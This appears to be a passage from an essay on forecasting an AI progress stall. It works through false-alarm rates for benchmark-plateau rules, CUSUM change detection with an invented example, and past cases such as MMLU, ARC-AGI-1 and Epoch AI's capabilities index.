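The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of benchmarks. If someone watches ten independent benchmarks for six months, each with a 7.6% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.076)^10, or 55%. Real benchmarks are not independent. If all ten moved together, the chance would be only 7.6%, but a false alarm would appear on all ten at once and look very convincing. In either case, the question writer should choose the benchmark before seeing which one goes flat.

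Clustered releases make long gaps more common. On 5 February 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. If the same number of new leaders arrived in pairs at random times, the median wait for the next pair would be 14 weeks, and the chance of six months without a new leader would rise from 8% to 28%.

The last column of the table shows the probability that an alarm is real, assuming that progress has stopped in one case in ten and that a real stop always triggers the alarm. The calculation uses the false-alarm rate for a single test when new leaders arrive one at a time.

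| Months without a new leader | False alarm, one test | False alarm, leaders in pairs | At least one false alarm in ten independent tests | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 53% | 96% | 29% |
| 6 | 8% | 28% | 55% | 59% |
| 9 | 2% | 15% | 19% | 84% |
| 12 | 0.6% | 8% | 6% | 95% |

A three-month rule gives an early warning, but most of its alarms are false. A 12-month rule is right 95% of the time on these assumptions, but it triggers only a year after progress stops. The choice depends on what the forecast is for, and Sempere argues that forecasts are most valuable when they inform a specific decision. A research group deciding whether to start work on a harder test could act after three months, because a mistake would do little harm. Someone planning to tell a government that progress has ended should wait at least a year.

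The 8% six-month figure is probably too high for the period it comes from. If new leaders arrived at random with a median wait of seven weeks, the average wait would be about ten weeks, because a few long gaps would pull it up. But from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the average lead was also about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, so new leaders arrived more regularly than they would at random. Using seven weeks as the average instead of the median lowers the figure to about 2%.

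This regularity may not last. GPT-4 led for 352 days before Claude 3 Opus overtook it, and a forecaster who used only the later leads would have thought such a long lead almost impossible. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and says several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant gains counted. A question that requires a minimum gain therefore has a higher false-alarm rate than the one in the table.

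### A running test

The Tidewater question can also miss a stall that begins partway through the year. If a strong model appears in January 2027 and progress then stops, the answer for 2027 is No. A second question covering 2028 would detect the stall only at the end of that year, almost two years after it began.

A running test avoids this problem by updating after every new result. The best-known is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which engineers have used since the 1950s to notice when a production process goes wrong. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the rule as

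Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ), starting from W₀ = 0

W is the running total, and ℓ measures how much better the latest result fits a stall than normal progress. ℓ is the logarithm of the ratio of the result's likelihood in a stall to its likelihood under normal progress. When progress is normal, ℓ is negative on average and W keeps falling back to zero. In a stall, ℓ is positive on average and W climbs until it reaches a threshold b, which triggers an alarm.

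Suppose an index normally gains four points a quarter, with a standard deviation of two points, and would gain nothing on average in a stall. If the gains follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both cases, ℓ simplifies to 2 minus the quarter's gain. Here is an invented series in which a stall begins in quarter 6:

| Quarter | Gain | ℓ = 2 − gain | Running total W | Gain over last four quarters |
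|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −3 | 0 | |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 | |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 4 | 6 | −4 | 0 | 15 |
| 5 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 14 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

In quarter 3, a weak gain raises W to 1, but the strong gain in quarter 4 returns it to zero. After the stall begins, W rises every quarter. With a threshold of 4, the alarm goes off in quarter 8.

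A rule that flags a stall when the index gains less than five points over the last four quarters would flag one in quarter 9. If the rule applied only to calendar years, it would not flag year two (quarters 5 to 8), when the index gained six points, and it could flag a stall no earlier than quarter 12.

A higher threshold, like a longer window, causes fewer false alarms but detects a stall later. If the assumptions about the gains are right, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^b quarters for a threshold of b. That is about 55 quarters, or 14 years, for a threshold of 4, and 20 quarters for a threshold of 3. A threshold of 3 would have caught the stall in quarter 7, while a threshold of 1 would have raised a false alarm in quarter 3. In a simulation by Xie and colleagues, a small change occurs at observation 500. CUSUM detects it 60 observations later with a threshold of 2, but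 raises a false alarm at observation 112 with a threshold of 1.

CUSUM is slow to detect a partial slowdown. Xie and colleagues give the average delay as roughly b/D, where D measures how different the results look before and after the change. In the example, D is 2 for a complete stop, so the delay is about two quarters. If the pace only halves, D is 0.5, and the delay is about eight quarters even if the forecaster recalculates ℓ to look for a halving.

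Typical factory settings would be even slower. They suit a machine that makes thousands of parts but not an index with four results a year. In an example from the software vendor SigmaXL, CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 465 observations and detects a shift of one standard deviation after about ten. With one observation a quarter, that means a false alarm about every 116 years and a delay of about two and a half years.

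CUSUM in this form also assumes that the quarterly gains are independent and that their normal average is known. A model released a week late can move its gain into the next quarter, making one quarter look weak and the next strong. Epoch AI dealt with uneven releases in its study of past trends by drawing straight lines between consecutive records. A forecaster watching for a stall cannot do this, because the next record has not arrived.

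A running test such as CUSUM is better for monitoring an index, while a fixed window is better for a forecasting question. Anyone can settle a fixed-window question by subtracting one score from another. With CUSUM, people would first have to agree on the normal pace, the spread and the threshold.

### The rules applied to past cases

The table applies a simplified version of the question to five cases. For the four benchmarks, the alarm triggers if a record with at least ten points of headroom gains less than 15% of that headroom in 12 months. For the ECI, it triggers if no new leader appears in 12 months. Nobody checked the results on fresh questions at the time, and the available data do not always show how many models people tested, so the table assumes that both of those rules would have been met.

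| Case | Does the alarm trigger? | When | Was the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, from GPT-4 | Only with a ceiling near 97% and 5-shot scores alone | March 2024 | Right about 2023, but a poor guide to 2024 |
| Word sense disambiguation, from 2021 | Probably, with the ceiling as estimated in 2026; not with the 80% limit accepted earlier | 2022 | Mostly right, though faulty labels also held scores down |
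| ARC-AGI-1, from 2020 | Yes | By the end of 2023 | Right that a method was missing, but too pessimistic about existing models |
| SWE-bench Verified, from November 2025 | No | – | Right, because the record rose 13 points within five months |
| ECI, from GPT-4 | No, by two weeks | – | Right, because progress soon resumed |

On MMLU, the required gain is only 1.6 points, but the answer depends on the ceiling and the protocol, just as it did with a three-point threshold. Even when the alarm triggers, it is late, because the 12 months ended in mid-March 2024, two weeks after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on the ECI.

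With the accepted limit of 80%, no one would have asked about a stall in word sense disambiguation. The best systems of 2021 scored about 83% on a corrected test, and a later correction raised one small system's score by three points. The same increase would have put the best 2021 systems at about 86%, roughly ten points below the best model of 2026, which is just enough headroom to trigger the alarm.

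For ARC-AGI-1, the alarm triggers when the record rises by less than about 12 points in a year. The record rose by only 13 points between 2020 and 2023, so the gain could have reached 12 points in at most one of those years. There was no contest in 2021, so that year would be void for having too few new entries. The alarm must therefore have triggered in 2022 or 2023. The verdict was correct for the programs of the time, but Greenblatt's result with GPT-4o soon showed how much a better method could raise a language model's score.

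A shorter window would have changed two verdicts. A three-month rule would have triggered on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, less than two months before the record jumped to 93.9%. A six-month rule would have triggered on the ECI in September 2023. Nobody released a better model for another five months, so that alarm would have been correct at the time, but anyone who took it as a sign of a lasting slowdown would have been wrong.

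The flat stretches on MMLU, SWE-bench Verified and the ECI lasted 14 months or less and ended when developers released better models. Those on ARC-AGI-1 and in word sense disambiguation lasted for years, and ending them also required new methods or corrected labels. On MMLU, SWE-bench Verified and word sense disambiguation, whether the question was worth asking could depend on the estimate of the ceiling. Where the alarm triggered, it described the past year better than it predicted the next one. For example, the ARC-AGI-1 record rose from 33% to 55.5% in 2024, soon after the alarm triggered.

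### Whether so many rules make the question useless

A forecaster could object that a Yes on the Tidewater question is too unlikely to be worth predicting. Four things can make a Yes void: too little headroom after a correction, too few new models, an abandoned test or a withheld model. If each independently has a 10% chance of happening, only 66% of real stalls would produce a Yes. If one year in ten contains a stall, the chance of a Yes falls to about 7%. Ten independent questions like this would have a 50% chance of producing no Yes, which would reward forecasters for always predicting no change.

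Looser wording would save work but cause other problems. Sempere points out that if a question leaves its terms vague, forecasters end up predicting slightly different things, while precise terms take a lot of effort to write. A shorter question about a combined index avoids many of the Tidewater rules:

**Will the highest ECI score among models released by 31 December 2027 be less than five points above the highest score among models released by 31 December 2026?** Both scores are taken from those Epoch AI publishes on 31 January 2028.

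The index draws on more than 50 benchmarks, so a fault or leak in one matters less, and no single test's ceiling determines the answer. Five points is about a third of the recent annual pace. AIgazine, a secondary source, reports that Epoch AI estimates this pace at 15.3 points a year since April 2024, up from 8.1 before.

Taking both scores from one edition matters because the index changes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that seven newly added benchmarks feed into it. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. A later table from Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.29 to 161.00. Whether Fable 5 had taken the lead therefore depends on the edition. A five-point threshold makes such small revisions much less likely to change the answer.

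The shorter question also has a low false-alarm rate. At the recent pace, seven or eight new leaders appear each year and add about two points each, so a five-point gain takes three of them. If they arrive at random, the chance of fewer than three in a year, and so of a false Yes, is about 2%. If new leaders came half as often, the chance of a Yes would be 28%, and if they stopped, a Yes would be certain. A Yes would therefore be good evidence of a slowdown, but a No would not rule out a halving of the pace.

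This version cannot detect withheld models, and a Yes could also mean that Epoch AI had tested very few new ones. Sempere suggests covering a vague concept with several overlapping questions, though this takes more work and causes some repetition. Here, adding two short questions would be enough: "Will Epoch AI score at least four new flagship models in 2027?" and "Will a developer keep an announced general-purpose model from the public for 90 days or more?" Their answers would help explain a Yes without voiding the main question.
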